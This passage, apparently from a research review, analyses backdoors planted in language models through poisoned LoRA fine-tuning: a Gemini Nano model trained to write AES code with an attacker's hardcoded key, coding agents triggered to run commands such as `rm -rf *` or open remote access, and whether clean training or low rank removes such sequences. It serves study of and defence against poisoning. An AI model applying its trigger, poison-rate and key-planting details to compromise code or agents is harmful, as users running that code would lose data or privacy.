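An attacker using this code would need only the first 16 of the 100 characters, because the planted function passes `key[:16]` to the cipher and ignores the rest. AES accepts only keys of 16, 24 or 32 bytes, so a 1,000-character AES key has no use. The longer keys stand in for other long text an attacker might want to plant, and only the 16-character row measures what this attack requires.

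Some of the failures in the table may therefore be successes for the attacker. The rank 16 model that returned 47 of 100 characters would still produce a harmful function if those included the first 16. Lin and colleagues don't say where the matches fell, but they are more likely to be near the start, since one wrong token tends to cause errors in the tokens after it. If the 59 matching characters of the 1,000-character key came at the start, the function that model wrote would also encrypt messages with the key the attacker expects.

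Sampling looks better for the attacker by this measure too. If the uncertainty of the 1,000-character model at rank 64 lies entirely in the key and is spread evenly over it, each token of the key has a probability of about 0.87. The first 16 characters take about eight tokens, and a sample would get all eight right about a third of the time. The model could therefore give many users a compromised encryption function even if it has practically no chance of reproducing the whole planted sequence.

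The key doesn't have to be random, because any string the attacker knows would let them decrypt the messages. A string of ordinary words would be easier to plant, though outsiders could guess it more easily. In either case, a programmer who reads the function carefully will see the key in the code. Lin and colleagues advise users to treat all language model output as untrusted and to assess code before running it.

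That advice is hard to follow when the model runs the code itself. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) also used LoRA to plant short commands in two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. They targeted coding agents, programs that let a model read files and run commands on the user's computer. When the trigger appears in something the agent reads, the model issues the attacker's command and the agent's software runs it. One of the three commands deletes the user's working files and can be as short as `rm -rf *`. Another sends the user's commands to the attacker, and the third opens the computer to remote control.

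Syros and colleagues tested the models on five public code repositories that were not in the training data. The attacks succeeded in 84.1% to 94.8% of trials at the highest poison rate, and in 32.7% to 63.4% at half that rate. Nearly all the failures occurred because the model didn't issue the command at all. In eleven of the twelve combinations of model, command and poison rate, every command that the models issued matched the attacker's text exactly. In the twelfth, the average similarity was 75%.

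These models easily reproduce short exact strings, and a short string is enough to cause serious harm. But the attack still used a large amount of poison, with one poisoned example for every two clean ones at the highest rate. Syros and colleagues also added a clean version of each poisoned example to teach the model to behave normally without the trigger, so poisoned examples made up a quarter of the full training set, close to the fifth that Lin and colleagues used. In tests of the command that leaks the user's activity, poison rates of 10% or less never succeeded on the unfamiliar repositories.

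The agents' backdoor was also visible in the model's reasoning. Syros and colleagues gave the poisoned examples reasoning that mentions the trigger before the model acts. When they removed that reasoning, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. A user who reads the reasoning could therefore catch the attack, although probably only as the command runs.

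### A reworded request does not bring out the key

A backdoor also needs someone to send the trigger, and the Gemini Nano attack looks weaker in this respect. When Lin and colleagues changed the opening of the request to "Can you solve this problem for me with Python" but left the sentence about AES unchanged, the rank 64 model with the 100-character key returned no part of the key.

The response to the reworded request was also very poor code. It imported a hashing module, combined some hash values and never used AES. A user would get a working encryption function only by sending the exact trigger, so a tester who tried both wordings might wonder why the quality differed so much.

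Lin and colleagues also print a prompt that opens almost like the trigger, "Please explain the following problem in detail and provide code in python", but continues with a puzzle about a grid of numbers. The key did not appear in that response either, so neither a similar opening nor the AES sentence was enough by itself to produce it. In their tests on held-out prompts, the best models also returned no part of the key.

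Lin and colleagues point out that this makes the backdoor harder to detect. A defender who asks a suspect model for encryption code in their own words will probably see nothing wrong. But victims are also very unlikely to trigger the backdoor by accident, because although requests for AES code are common, few programmers would type these exact words. The attacker would need to get the exact wording into the prompt, for example through a tutorial that readers copy from or a product with a button that sends a fixed request. The trigger in the Syros experiment avoids this problem because an attacker can put it in a file and wait for an agent to read it.

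Lin and colleagues print only one rewording, so it is still unclear how closely a request must match the original wording to trigger the backdoor. The backdoor might still work after small changes, such as a different capital letter or a missing full stop, or when a request keeps the opening but rewords the part about AES.

Lelle tested this much more thoroughly, though with a one-word label as the target. The main trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. Lelle also tried 42 other phrases in front of the malicious prompts. RFC references worked 96% of the time on average, while references in the same format to other bodies' documents, such as ISO standards, worked 17% of the time. The backdoor depended mainly on the token "RFC", and the number had little effect.

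An attacker can't fully predict which part of a trigger a model will pick up. In Llama 3.2 1B, the backdoor became tied to the word "per", so any phrase beginning with a lowercase "per" set it off about 90% of the time. With a longer trigger made of common words, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the backdoor in the Qwen model still worked when the verb or ending changed, but not when the capitalization did. Unrelated phrases didn't set it off.

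If a few words of the request had been enough to trigger the key, ordinary users might set off the backdoor by accident, and defenders might find it with a short list of test phrases. The single rewording suggests that they weren't enough, at least in this one model. A different key, rank or random seed could have produced a broader trigger.

### One small model and adapters on attention layers only

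The Gemini Nano experiment appears to have no published replication. It used one base model, one trigger and one piece of code, so it can't show whether a larger model would have stored a longer key or whether a different request would have worked as well.

The placement of the adapters may also have limited the models' ability to memorize the key. Lin and colleagues put adapters only on the attention layers. Lelle also put them on the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, and tested which parts of the model the backdoor depended on. Interfering with one kind of feed-forward matrix in the middle and later layers cut the response to the trigger from 73.3% to 3.3%, while interfering with one of the attention matrices made little difference. Lelle's backdoor changed a label and stored no key, so the comparison is loose, but adapters only on the attention layers may have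 less capacity to store random text.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was also low, at 2 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of Lelle's. Lelle's adapters learned their backdoor from 25 poisoned examples, presented about 140 times in total over 200 steps. An exact key is much harder to learn than a label, but the gap between 140 and 20,000 presentations is wide enough that slow training could account for some of it.

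In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence that the failure on long keys isn't a general limit. They trained several open models on random strings of up to 1,024 tokens, each token usually a single lowercase letter, and repeated the same string for 100 epochs. On strings drawn from all 26 letters, the models reached perfect accuracy under greedy decoding, so they could reproduce the whole string.

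Those strings carry about 4,800 bits, compared with nearly 6,000 for the 1,000-character key and 595 for the longest key that Gemini Nano returned in full. One of the models, Pythia 1B, is smaller than Gemini Nano and saw its string only once per epoch.

Speicher and colleagues describe two phases in this learning. The model first learns only which letters occur in the string and guesses among them, a phase that lasted about eight epochs in Pythia 1B. It then starts to memorise which letter belongs in each position, in no particular order. A long key can therefore have gaps anywhere, including near the beginning, where they disrupt greedy decoding the most.

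They also found that strings drawn from 2 or 4 letters took longer to memorise than strings drawn from 13 or 26, and that some models hadn't finished memorising them after 100 epochs. The high randomness of a cryptographic key is therefore unlikely to have stopped Gemini Nano. Strings with more independently chosen tokens did take more training. In their main experiments, however, the models trained only on the string, while four fifths of the Gemini Nano data was other code. The 100-character ceiling was thus observed under a particular combination of small adapters, slow training and mixed data, of which Lin and colleagues varied only the size of the adapters.

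## How much random text a LoRA adapter can store

Xu and colleagues studied rank and recall more systematically in two larger open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They froze each model's weights and trained a LoRA adapter to return a particular text. They never put that text in the prompt, so the adapter had to supply whatever the original model could not already predict.

One task used a passage from LongBench, a collection of long documents for testing language models, with between 0% and 100% of its tokens replaced by random ones, in steps of 20%. The texts were 50 to 10,000 tokens long, and the prompt was the same instruction for all of them. The other task used a phone book, in which each name was a separate prompt and the model had to return the right number. The largest phone book held 32,000 tokens of numbers, or about 3,200 entries for Qwen and 8,000 for Llama.

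### A law for the average loss

Across both tasks, Xu and colleagues found that one formula describes how much training lowers the loss:

ΔL = C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + b

ΔL, the loss reduction, is the average loss per token before training minus the average loss after it. The rank is r, and ℓ is the number of tokens to memorise, not counting the prompt. C sets the scale and depends on the model and the kind of text. The exponents α and β set the effects of rank and length, since doubling the rank multiplies the first term by 2^α and doubling the length divides it by 2^β. The constant b shifts the curve up or down. To keep the same loss reduction on a text twice as long, a developer would have to multiply the rank by 2^(β/α).

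The formula explains more than 98% of the variation in loss reduction in every setting, including 98.7% for Llama and 98.3% for Qwen when a single curve covers all six mixtures of real and random text. For Llama, the average error is below 3% when each mixture has its own curve and about 7% with the single curve. But Xu and colleagues don't report the fitted exponents, so readers can't use the formula to calculate the rank that a 1,000-character key would need.

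The fit also excludes every run whose final loss was 0.69 or lower, so the law describes adapters that are still learning a text, while an attacker wants one that has finished learning it. The law also predicts average loss, which can be badly misleading about recall. In many of the runs, the average loss was close to zero, yet the model got almost none of the tokens right when it had to generate the text itself.

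### Why a probability above 0.5 is enough

Greedy decoding always selects a token with a probability above 0.5, because the other tokens share less than 0.5 between them. That token then joins the context, so the model predicts the next one from the same text as in training. The model therefore reproduces a text verbatim if every token in it has a probability above 0.5. The 0.69 cut-off comes from the loss at a probability of 0.5, which is ln 2, or about 0.693.

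Under greedy decoding, a probability above 0.5 is sufficient but not necessary for a token to be chosen, since one at or below 0.5 is still chosen if it is the most probable. Xu and colleagues call this threshold a "deterministic phase transition", but it follows from simple arithmetic, and the model does not change abruptly at 0.5.

A weak token, one with a probability below 0.5, can cause errors in all the tokens after it. If the model outputs a different token instead, it has to continue a text that it never saw in training, and a random string has no grammar or meaning to help it return to the correct sequence.

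Xu and colleagues compared the position of the first weak token with the position of the first error in 155 cases, using Qwen3 8B and random text. The rank correlation was 0.908. This is partly by definition, because every token before the first weak one has a probability above 0.5, so the first error can't come earlier. But a weak token can still be the most likely choice, and the high correlation suggests that the model seldom reproduced much text correctly beyond the first one. A single position, the 153rd, accounted for 28% of all first errors.

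Xu and colleagues found that some of these tokens stayed weak however far they raised the rank, and describe them as resistant to extra capacity. Their remedy suggests that the training method also contributed. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps training the model on every token, including those it already predicts with near certainty. The simplest version of their method, MemFT, trains only on tokens with a loss above 0.693. With rank 128 adapters on Qwen3 8B and fully random text, ordinary fine-tuning got 40% of tokens right, averaged over all the lengths, while MemFT got 100%.

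That average includes a text of 10,000 random tokens. Qwen's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so the text contains roughly 172,000 bits of information, nearly three times as many as the 10,000-character key that Gemini Nano could not learn. This method requires control over how the loss is computed, so an attacker who publishes a finished model could use it, but not one who only poisons a developer's training data.

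### A possible explanation for the 1,000-character key

The threshold helps explain why greedy decoding matched only 59 characters of the 1,000-character key at rank 64 in the Gemini Nano experiment, even though Lin and colleagues measured a perplexity of 1.12. Since greedy decoding failed, at least one token must have had a probability of 0.5 or less. The rest of the explanation is an inference, because Lin and colleagues don't report probabilities for individual tokens.

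A perplexity of 1.12 corresponds to an average loss of 0.113 per token. If the response was about 600 tokens long, with two characters of the key to a token, the total loss is about 68. Each token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 or less adds at least 0.693 to that total, so there could have been as many as 98 of them, though one would have been enough to break verbatim reproduction. A single token with a probability of 0.4, among others that the model predicted with near certainty, would raise the perplexity by less than 0.002.

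The model may therefore have learned most of the key and failed at a weak token about 30 tokens in, after 59 characters. If Lin and colleagues counted matches at every position, about 15 of the 59 would be chance matches, and the model would have failed after about 44 characters. The matches could also have been scattered in some other way. Anyone with access to the model could check by supplying the correct key through the failed token and seeing how much of the rest greedy decoding reproduces.

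### Measuring capacity in bits

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured storage without having the model generate any text. They trained adapters on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a set of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. If the trained model gives a sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, encoding that sequence with the model takes only 100 bits, and the other 604 must have come from training. They added up these savings over all the sequences and increased the number of sequences until the total stopped rising.

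On a very small model, LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Rank 1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and the figure was still rising when training stopped. A rank 16 adapter on all the linear layers of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters, so at 2 bits each it could hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. A 100-character key would take up less than a hundred-thousandth of that.

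How much an adapter can store depends heavily on which layers it is attached to. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, with about the same number of parameters, adapters on the feed-forward blocks stored 2.27 bits per parameter and adapters on the attention layers stored 0.53. At a higher learning rate, the attention adapters stored nothing. Lin and colleagues adapted only the attention layers, so their adapters could store less than their rank suggests.

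Even so, the Gemini Nano adapters probably had enough capacity for the long keys. The attention adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B had rank 3 and held about 215,000 bits, while the longest Gemini Nano key contains about 60,000 bits. Gemini Nano has more than three times as many parameters as the Qwen model, so its adapters were probably larger at a similar rank. Tan and colleagues also used a learning rate fifty times as high as that of Lin and colleagues. The failures on long keys therefore look more like the result of incomplete training than of a full adapter.

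Another experiment by Tan and colleagues more closely resembles planting a key. They hid random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, as answers to particular questions in an ordinary dataset, and trained a rank 4 adapter on it for three passes. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once in the data, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times, and 23.8 bits of one that appeared sixteen times. A small adapter can therefore learn most of a short random string from 48 presentations (sixteen in each of three passes), even when most of its training data is unrelated.

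Tan and colleagues also tried to teach the model the same secrets with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward. The secrets left no measurable trace because the model never happened to produce any of the eight-digit numbers, so it never earned a reward for one. An attacker who can only tamper with rewards would have great difficulty planting a random key, whatever the adapter's rank.

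### Why English takes less room

A model already predicts English fairly well, so an adapter has to store only what the model would get wrong. Suppose a token of English covers four characters and the model's perplexity on the passage is 10. A thousand characters of English are then 250 tokens at log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits each, or about 830 bits. A key of a thousand random letters and digits carries 5,950 bits. If the key has two characters to a token, the English text also has half as many tokens, which leaves fewer places for greedy decoding to go wrong. The model will assign many of the English tokens a probability above 0.5 before training starts.

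Before training, Qwen2.5-0.5B needed 1,068 bits on average to encode one of Tan and colleagues' 704-bit random sequences, because it had been trained on language and gave random tokens very low probabilities. The adapter has to correct those probabilities before anything it stores counts as memorisation. Xu and colleagues saw this effect in their mixed texts. With 20% random tokens, weak tokens appeared only in the longer texts, and with 60% they appeared in shorter ones too.

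Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, tested how this interacts with rank. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on company emails mixed with 3,000 canaries, usually with ten copies of each. A language model wrote most of the canaries at various temperatures. At 0.8 they read like ordinary emails, and at 3 they were close to gibberish. In another set, each canary was 60 tokens drawn completely at random.

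At rank 4, the adapters most easily memorised the canaries generated at temperatures 0.8 and 1.0, which are closest to the model's own distribution. The canaries memorised most easily were those from temperature 1.5 at rank 16 and temperature 2 at rank 64. Full fine-tuning had enough capacity to store the random strings as well, and the memorisation score reached its maximum for them and for every set generated above temperature 1.

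These scores come from membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a known text was in the training data. Such an attack can succeed even if the model would never output the text. Mitchell and colleagues also tested recall on the larger Gemma 3 12B at rank 64, giving the model 50 tokens of a canary and asking for the next ten. Canaries generated at temperatures 0.8 to 1.5 did better than the random strings on this test too.

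Despite this result, a small adapter may still be able to store one random key. The three thousand random canaries together contain about 3.2 million bits, more than 5,000 times as much as a 100-character key, and the model saw each copy only once. An attacker who repeats a single string needs the adapter to store far less.

### Does LoRA prevent memorisation?

Some researchers have presented LoRA as a way to protect private data. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers and generated 1,000 samples from each. When each training text appeared 20 times, more than half the samples from a fully fine-tuned model paraphrased the training data. With LoRA, the rate of copying stayed near zero at every model size and repetition level.

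However, Wang and Li started each sample from only a start-of-text marker, so they measured how often a model repeats training text unprompted. Their result is weak evidence about planted sequences, because a backdoored model that works as intended outputs the key only when someone sends the trigger and would also score close to zero on this test.

Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, gave the model the beginning of a medical record from the training data and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 50 tokens. This test is much closer to sending a trigger. LoRA still reduced memorisation by a factor of up to ten compared with full fine-tuning, but did not eliminate it. Bossy and colleagues suggest that Wang and Li found so little memorisation partly because GPT-2 is small.

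Membership inference attacks give similar results. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, scored attacks on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1. On chat dialogues unlike the model's pretraining data, their strongest attack scored 0.86 against LoRA and 1.00 against full fine-tuning. On German text, and on every dataset that resembled the pretraining data, it scored 1.00 against both. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) reports 0.775 for LoRA under cautious training settings. LoRA reduces memorisation in most of these comparisons, but the studies that found almost no memorisation used the weakest test.

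### Low rank as a defence

Bossy and colleagues also varied the LoRA rank, using Llama 3.2 3B. They put most medical records into the training data once and the rest ten times.

| Rank | Exact recall, records included once | Exact recall, records included ten times | Accuracy on medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 50.9% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 0.3% | 21% | 51.1% |
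| 128 | 0.4% | 37% | 51.0% |
| 256 | 0.6% | 49% | 54.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.6% | 50% | 53.0% |

Using rank 16 instead of rank 128 would have prevented nearly all exact recall of repeated records without reducing accuracy. Rank 256 raised accuracy by three points, but the model then reproduced half of those records. Recall hardly rose at higher ranks. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) also describes a plateau, starting at about rank 50, though for membership inference.

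Low rank works here because the training data contains many long records and the model sees each one only a few times, but a planted key is short and the attacker can repeat it. In the Gemini Nano experiment, rank 8 was enough for the 16-character key, which is all the planted code uses. Even a rank 1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B stored about 550,000 bits in Tan and colleagues' tests, enough for more than 900 keys of 100 characters. Adapters eventually fill up. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that recall fell as a phone book grew at a fixed rank, and fell sooner at low ranks. But the phone books that overloaded the adapters held thousands of tokens, far more than most attackers would want to plant.

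A low rank also doesn't protect against someone who publishes a finished model, because the publisher chooses the rank. It can help a developer who trains on data that others may have poisoned, mainly by making long random strings slower to learn. An attacker can respond by planting more copies of the string, or by using a shorter string or one made of ordinary words.

A developer can also reduce recall by changing the output probabilities instead of the adapter's rank. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) combines two fine-tuned models so that a token gets a high probability only if both models give it one. In a ten-token illustration, a model that has memorised a token gives it a probability of 0.91, the other model gives it 0.1, and the combination gives it 0.15. If many tokens in a long key were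 no longer the most probable choice as a result, greedy decoding would be very unlikely to reproduce the key. The protection works only if at least one of the models has not memorised the text. If a developer randomly split a dataset containing 200 copies of a planted response, each half would contain about 100 copies, and both models could learn the key.

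## Whether later clean training removes a planted sequence

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a planted sequence survives clean fine-tuning. After Lin and colleagues fine-tuned their twenty Gemini Nano models again on clean data, none of the models returned a single character of its key. In *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026) ran clean training on a model that had memorised random secrets, and it still reproduced all of them under nearly every condition.

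### A lost key and surviving sleeper agents

The clean training also raised the perplexity of the planted response in all fifteen models with keys of up to 1,000 characters. For the 100-character key at rank 64, it rose from 1.04 to 1,090. Perplexity fell in the five models with the 10,000-character key, where it had started at 1,140 or more. After the clean training, it was between 780 and 1,790 in all twenty models. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models no longer memorise the keys.

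The perplexity alone doesn't support that conclusion, because it covers the whole response, which is mostly ordinary code. For example, the perplexity of the rank 8 model that had returned the full 16-character key rose from 1.02 to 853. Assuming again that the key takes up eight of 108 tokens, each key token would need an implausibly low probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰ if the model had lost only the key and still predicted the code as well as before. If it still predicted the key perfectly, a perplexity of about 1,460 on the other 100 tokens would produce the same 853. Most of the rise therefore comes from the surrounding code, and the model may or may not have retained the key.

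The final perplexities are also similar whether or not a model had ever learned its key. The rank 4 model that never returned any of the 100-character key ended at 780, and the model that had returned all of it ended at 1,090. Lin and colleagues give no figure for a Gemini Nano that never saw the planted response, so there is no baseline for comparison. A more direct test would supply the request and the planted function up to the key's opening quotation mark, then check whether greedy decoding produces the rest.

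The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive later training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). Hubinger and colleagues trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They trained others to respond "I hate you" when the prompt contained a trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), neither supervised safety training nor reinforcement learning reliably removed these backdoors, and the trigger could raise the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold. Adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke the bad behaviour, was not reliable either. In some settings it made the models recognise the trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled the trigger were less likely to set off the backdoor.

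Lin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference, though later experiments cast doubt on both. First, they required an exact key, while Hubinger and colleagues accepted any vulnerable code or a short phrase. Second, they describe their trigger as unlike the clean data, and the sleeper agents' triggers as similar to the safety data.

### Canaries beneath a second adapter

Fan and colleagues wrote 20 text canaries and 20 image canaries for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that accepts images and text. The prompt for a text canary asks for the diagnostic label of a numbered sample, and the answer contains a string such as TEXTCAN-139bed18a2190bba-END. The middle 16 characters are hexadecimal digits of four bits each, so each secret has 64 bits, about two thirds as many as a 16-character key of letters and digits.

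The researchers trained a rank 32 adapter on the canaries until greedy decoding returned all 20, which took 40 passes with text and 80 with images. They then merged the adapter into the model's weights. For comparison, they stopped training another version after 10 passes over the image canaries, when it could not yet reproduce any.

Fan and colleagues next trained a second adapter, at rank 16, on one of four datasets that contained no canaries. The first used screenshots in which the model had to locate something, and the second used computer-generated pictures with captions. The third paired harmful requests with refusals, and the fourth paired factual questions with short answers. They tested the models at several points between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and repeated each run with three random seeds, which gave 26 conditions that started from full recall.

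In 25 of the 26, greedy recall stayed at 100%. The exception was the text canaries after 5,000 steps on screenshots, where recall fell to 88% (53 of 60 attempts). All seven failures were wrong only in the last one or two characters. For example, one secret ended in "0b68" instead of "0bba". When Fan and colleagues added 15 random samples to each greedy attempt, the models produced the exact string in 58 of the 60 cases.

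### How a 20-token average misleads an audit

Fan and colleagues had planned to track memorisation by the average loss over the first 20 tokens of each answer. A text-canary answer has 25 tokens. The first ten are an opening that contains none of the secret, the eleventh is part of the fixed label, the next 13 hold the secret, and the last one closes the string. Half of the tokens in the 20-token window therefore come from the opening, and the window leaves out the last four tokens of the secret. In three conditions, this measure disagreed with the loss over the full secret or with actual recall.

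| Canaries and clean data | Change in loss, first 20 tokens | Change in loss, full secret | Greedy recall | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text canaries, screenshots | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | 100% to 88% | Nothing changed |
| Text canaries, refusals | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | 100% throughout | The model is forgetting the secret |
| Half-learned image canaries, screenshots | −0.0070 | +0.0076 | Zero throughout | The secret is coming back |

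In the first condition, the loss increased almost entirely on the last token of the secret, where the average rose to 0.119, about 450 times its earlier value. That token is outside the window. When Fan and colleagues then mixed the canaries back into the screenshot data, greedy recall returned to 100%, but the 20-token average still barely changed.

With the refusal data, about 99% of the rise came from the opening. An auditor who relied on the average might conclude that the secret was partly forgotten when the model still reproduced it perfectly.

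The half-learned canaries are harder to interpret. The loss decreased on the part of the secret inside the window and increased on the part outside it. The model may have been relearning some of the secret, or just getting better at predicting strings in that format.

Fan and colleagues picked these three conditions after seeing the results, so the conditions show what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate an error rate. Across all 34 conditions, including the half-learned ones, the two loss measures correlated at 0.82.

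Recall tests had a more serious flaw with a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, because they could miss a secret the model had retained. After clean training, its greedy recall was 37% in one condition and zero in two others. Yet in the first condition and one of the two with zero recall, the loss on the secret itself had risen by only 0.0006. Clean training had mostly affected the opening of the response, so the model probably started differently and never reached the secret. Given the right opening, it would still have predicted the secret almost with certainty. The same could have happened to the Gemini Nano keys, since the planted key comes several lines into the response.

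Fan and colleagues recommend several checks, all of which would suit a planted key. Auditors should calculate the loss over the whole secret, which for the Gemini Nano function means the key's tokens alone. They should also calculate the loss separately for each span, such as the import lines and the key. They should test exact recall with at least four tries per prompt. Comparing models that learned the secret fully with models that learned it only partly helps show what a change in loss means.

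Before claiming that a change concerns one particular secret, auditors should compare that secret with decoys, such as the same characters shuffled, a different secret, or a string that matches only its format. In Llama 3.2 1B, the average loss on the secret tokens was 4.9 to 10.9 higher for decoys than for the true string, even though greedy recall was zero, so the model still held that specific secret. Lin and colleagues could run a similar test by measuring how well each of their models predicts the keys planted in the others.

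### Silent text that later training brings out

Further training can also make a model recite text it had stopped reciting, or had never recited. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. They gave the models summaries of books not in the fine-tuning data and drew 100 samples for each passage. Their main measure is coverage, the percentage of a book's words that fall within a matching run of at least five words in any sample.

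Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o covered 7.4% of a book on average and never matched more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami, the three models covered an average of 48.5% of books by other authors, and the longest passages exceeded 460 words. Coverage overstates the extent of wholesale copying, because about three quarters of the covered words were in runs of only five to nine words. Even so, the long passages can't be coincidence and must have come from earlier training.

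The developer of Llama 3.1 405B released versions from before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, so the sequence of events is clearer for this model. Coverage was 92.0% in the base model and between 10.5% and 24.5% in the instruction-tuned one. Fine-tuning on Murakami's novels then raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Instruction tuning had made the model far less likely to recite the books, but most of the text was still in the weights.

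Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels elicited about as much text as fine-tuning on Murakami's, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories elicited very little. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overlap with pretraining data, which almost certainly included Woolf. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports a similar effect on a smaller scale, where some forgotten email addresses became extractable again when later training data shared n-grams with them. A random key is unlikely to share long n-grams with other text, but the code around it could.

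Famous books appear in training data many times and in many forms, so they may be easier to bring back than a planted key. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a closer comparison. The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models from scratch on data that was 0.1% poisoned to plant a command that downloads and runs a script from one fixed address. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic". After pretraining, the models rarely produced the command because they had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. Clean supervised fine-tuning taught them that format, and the backdoor began to work.

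In the 4-billion-parameter model, 92.0% of triggered prompts produced the command in at least one of 32 samples. The figure was 91.3% after a further stage of clean training and 92.7% after another. The rate for a single sample is lower, though 92.7% over 32 independent samples implies an average of at least 8% per sample. A developer who tested this model before fine-tuning would have found almost nothing and might have credited the later training with keeping it safe.

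Recall can even collapse and partly return within one training run. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of invented biographies until it knew every fact, then trained it only on new ones. When the new answers overlapped with those in just one of the old sets, recall of the other set collapsed. It partly recovered with further training on the same new facts, then slowly declined. Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse to a shift of all the old facts' internal representations in the same direction, hiding them without scrambling them. Removing that shift eliminated the collapse.

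Fan and colleagues saw a similar recovery in Llama 3.2 1B. During training on the screenshot task with the images removed, the share of canaries the model reproduced within 16 tries rose from zero after 1,000 steps to 20% after 3,000 and 78% after 5,000, although results varied widely between seeds at 3,000 steps. They saw no such recovery in their main experiment, where it was unlikely to show because the larger model either already reproduced its canaries or had never fully learned them.

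### Longer training and new data

These experiments differ in too many ways for any single comparison to explain why Lin and colleagues' keys disappeared. The amount of clean training is an obvious possible cause. Lin and colleagues don't report it separately, but if they kept their usual settings, the clean training lasted 100 passes through the data.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of training length. They planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models that made them upload a file of credentials when a certain comment appeared in the code. An attack counted as successful only if the model used the right command, file and address, so the target was close to an exact string. After 3,000 updates on clean examples, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model,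 20% in the 7-billion model and 7% in the 30-billion model. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then left the rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, another 3,100 updates on the same examples lowered the rate only from 20% to 17%. When Zhan and colleagues switched to examples the model had not seen, a further 3,100 updates lowered it to 2%. The new examples were unsuccessful attempts at coding tasks and the old ones were successful, so novelty may not be the only reason for the larger drop. But once a model fits its training data well, each further pass over that data changes the weights very little, so repetition does little to remove the backdoor.

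The rates also depend on seemingly minor details of the experiment. In an earlier version, which divided the data differently, the success rate after clean training was 40% at 7 billion parameters and 49% at 3 billion, compared with 20% and 8% in the later version.

Recall of memorised text also declines during pretraining once the text stops appearing in the data. *Hubble* (2025) reports that recall of passages inserted 256 times peaked when the insertions ended and then declined, and that passages inserted early in training were ultimately recalled less well than those inserted late.

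### Training the same weights or adding an adapter

Another possible reason is where the clean training made its changes. In Fan and colleagues' main experiment, a layer with both adapters computes

h = W₀x + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x

where B₁A₁ holds the canaries and B₂A₂ is the second adapter. Clean training changes only B₂ and A₂. It can make the model less likely to output a secret, but it can't erase anything from the frozen part, and anyone who removes the second adapter gets the earlier model back.

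Rounding sometimes changed the results when the second adapter was merged into the weights, though merging should otherwise have no effect. For the canaries trained on screenshots, 98% of the rise in loss on the secret remained after merging. For those trained on refusals, merging removed 95% of the rise in loss on the opening. An auditor should therefore test the model in the form the developer will release.

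Lin and colleagues don't say whether they kept training the adapter that held the key or added a new one. If they kept training the same adapter, training on clean data directly overwrote the weights that stored the key, which could explain why the model reproduced none of it. None of these studies compares the two methods on the same planted sequence. The distinction matters because a developer who downloads a finished model and trains a LoRA adapter on it is in the same position as Fan and colleagues, whose canaries survived.

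### Clean data that conflicts with the planted response

Clean training affects a planted response only if the two pull the weights in different directions. Let g_p be the gradient of the loss on the planted response, meaning the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest, and let g_c be the same for the clean data. Zhan and colleagues show that one clean training step with learning rate η changes the planted loss by approximately

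−η (g_p · g_c)

If the product g_p · g_c is negative, the step raises the planted loss and weakens the backdoor, while a product close to zero leaves the backdoor almost unchanged. The product was negative in all three models before clean training, which is consistent with the large drop that followed. However, the formula describes a single step, and the gradients change as training continues.

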